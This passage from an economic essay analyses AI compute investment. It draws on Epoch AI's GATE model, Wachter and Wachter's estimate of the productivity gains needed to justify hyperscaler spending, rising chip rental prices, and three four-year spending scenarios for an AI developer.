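Epoch AI built the same feedback into GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a simulation of the world economy. The technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes a single planner who chooses how much to consume and invest to benefit a typical household over time. Investment in chips, factories and research increases the available compute, which lets developers train models that automate more kinds of work and run more copies of them. The economy then produces more, and the planner can invest part of the extra output in AI, although expanding capacity quickly costs more.

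With its default settings, this model immediately devotes 20% of world GDP to AI investment, which Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article introducing the model, calls unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the model's ideal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Its main explanation is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, it would be worth paying an enormous amount to automate it sooner.

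Potlogea and Ho tried to find out why actual investors spend so much less. Accounting for the benefits of an AI company's research to other companies barely changed the initial investment in the model. When they also made investors uncertain whether AI could automate more than 30% of tasks, the initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, worry about the cost of robots for physical work, or see something that the model gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason, but they took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

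Unlike any company, the simulated planner also does not have to persuade lenders, and in the default version it knows how well AI will work. GATE gives a good reason not to treat any fixed share of GDP as a hard limit, but does not show what share real investors would accept. At its recent growth rate, the industry would reach even a ceiling of 10% of world GDP in less than five years.

### What the investment implies, if investors are right

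Wachter and Wachter, whose study is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, took actual investment as given and asked how productive AI would have to be to justify it. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. The paper treats this as just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, so they must have owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 the five will have invested an estimated $2,452 billion. If the ideal amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, then:

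increase in productivity = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 times

The 0.75 is the share of the original equipment still in use after the first year. The 3 × 0.25 accounts for three more years of replacing a quarter of the enlarged stock. With a smaller productivity gain, the companies would be losing money on the investment.

The estimate depends heavily on 2027, which accounts for 44% of the total even though none of the companies has issued a formal forecast for that year. If their 2027 spending only matched their 2026 spending, the result would be 2.4.

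Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so it is not a measured probability. The table shows annual investment in 2031, assuming companies can adjust how much equipment they own without delay.

| Further jumps in productivity | Assumed chance | Investment in 2031 | Compared with 2027 |
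|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 60% lower |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 9% higher |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 2.9 times |

Spending could therefore fall by more than half even if every dollar invested up to 2027 pays off. Once the companies owned as much equipment as they could profitably use, they would only need to replace what wore out. A sharp fall in investment would not by itself prove that buyers were disappointed with AI.

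But many investors can make the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method measures the productivity gain managers believe in, which may not exist. Companies may also spend too much because each hopes to win the same customers. Calculated separately for each company, the gain that would justify its investment ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Someone applying the same reasoning to Britain in 1847 would have inferred excellent prospects from record railway investment, just before that investment collapsed.

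High investment is weak evidence that future revenue will cover it. Payments from customers are better evidence, especially if those customers do not depend on AI investors for funding.

### When computing becomes more expensive

The calculations above mostly assume that a dollar buys more computing every year. But in early 2026 the cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the capacity of the world's AI systems to process tokens (pieces of text) was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Axios also reported that record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money went towards leases and power contracts for later years.

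If a developer quadruples its budget while rental prices rise 30%, it gets only 3.1 times as much compute, instead of the six times it would have got at the usual rate of improvement. Scarcity also means that a developer reaches a spending ceiling sooner if it keeps its compute growing at a fixed rate. To get five times as much compute each year, it would have to raise annual spending 6.5-fold instead of 3.4-fold. Starting from $40 billion, its spending would reach 1% of US GDP in 1.1 years instead of 1.7.

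Rents could rise much further if models became more useful. At $1.50 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $13,000. If a model running on that chip could do work worth $130,000 a year, a customer could pay several times the present rent and still profit. Developers with the best models could then outbid everyone else for chips, leaving less profitable uses of AI without them. But these developers' revenue would rise along with their costs, so expensive compute would not necessarily stop them.

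A shortage and a spending ceiling are unlikely to coexist for long. If buyers stopped increasing their budgets, new factories and data centres would gradually catch up with demand, and prices should start falling again.

### Three scenarios for the next four years

The scenarios below all start with a developer spending $40 billion a year on compute in late 2026 and assume that compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. None continues the recent fourfold annual growth in spending, because four more years of it would raise the developer's spending to $10.2 trillion a year, almost a third of US GDP.

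| | Gradual slowdown | Sudden stop in credit | Growth sustained by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth factor in each year | 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1.05 | 2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Annual spending after four years | $151 billion | $60 billion | $640 billion |
| Share of 2026 US GDP | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Compute bought per year, compared with 2026 | 19 times | 7 times | 79 times |

In a **gradual slowdown**, sales keep rising but more slowly, lenders stay calm, and new sites take longer to build. The developer's spending is close to what Anthropic has already committed to pay through 2030. This scenario becomes more likely if hyperscalers forecast slower growth in capital expenditure while their chips stay busy, or if the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI compute. Another year of 70% or higher growth in the industry's investment, or a new round of large commitments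 for 2028 and 2029, would make it less likely.

In a **sudden stop in credit**, revenue falls short of what lenders expected, they refuse new loans at the end of the first year, and the developer has to halve its budget. The clearest warning would be lenders demanding guarantees for debt they used to buy without them. Other warnings would be a downgrade of a major guarantor, or a supplier having to pay because a customer had defaulted. Chip rents falling while developers were still opening new sites would also be a bad sign, because it would suggest that supply had overtaken demand. The danger would recede if hyperscalers could again pay for their investment from operating cash flow.

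A credit crisis might reduce compute less than the table suggests. If suppliers responded by cutting the price of complete systems by 60%, a surviving developer could buy about 18 times as much compute as in 2026, almost the same as in the gradual slowdown, though bankrupt developers would get none.

**Growth sustained by revenue.** In this scenario, the developer's annual revenue doubles every year, from $68 billion to $1.09 trillion, and the developer keeps spending 59% of it on compute. Revenue of $1.09 trillion would equal about 2% of what the world's workers now earn. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calculated that if AI laboratories' revenue kept tripling each year, it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify training investments of a similar size.

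The main evidence for this scenario would be revenue that keeps growing at least as fast as compute spending. Multi-year customer contracts would also support it, as would chip rents that hold up as large new sites open. Heavy discounts, or a fall in revenue per dollar spent on compute the year before, would be evidence against it.

GDP growth is an ambiguous sign of whether customers can afford to keep paying for AI, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone later uses them profitably. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, with investment among the main contributors. Faster productivity growth in the industries that buy AI would be much better evidence that they can.
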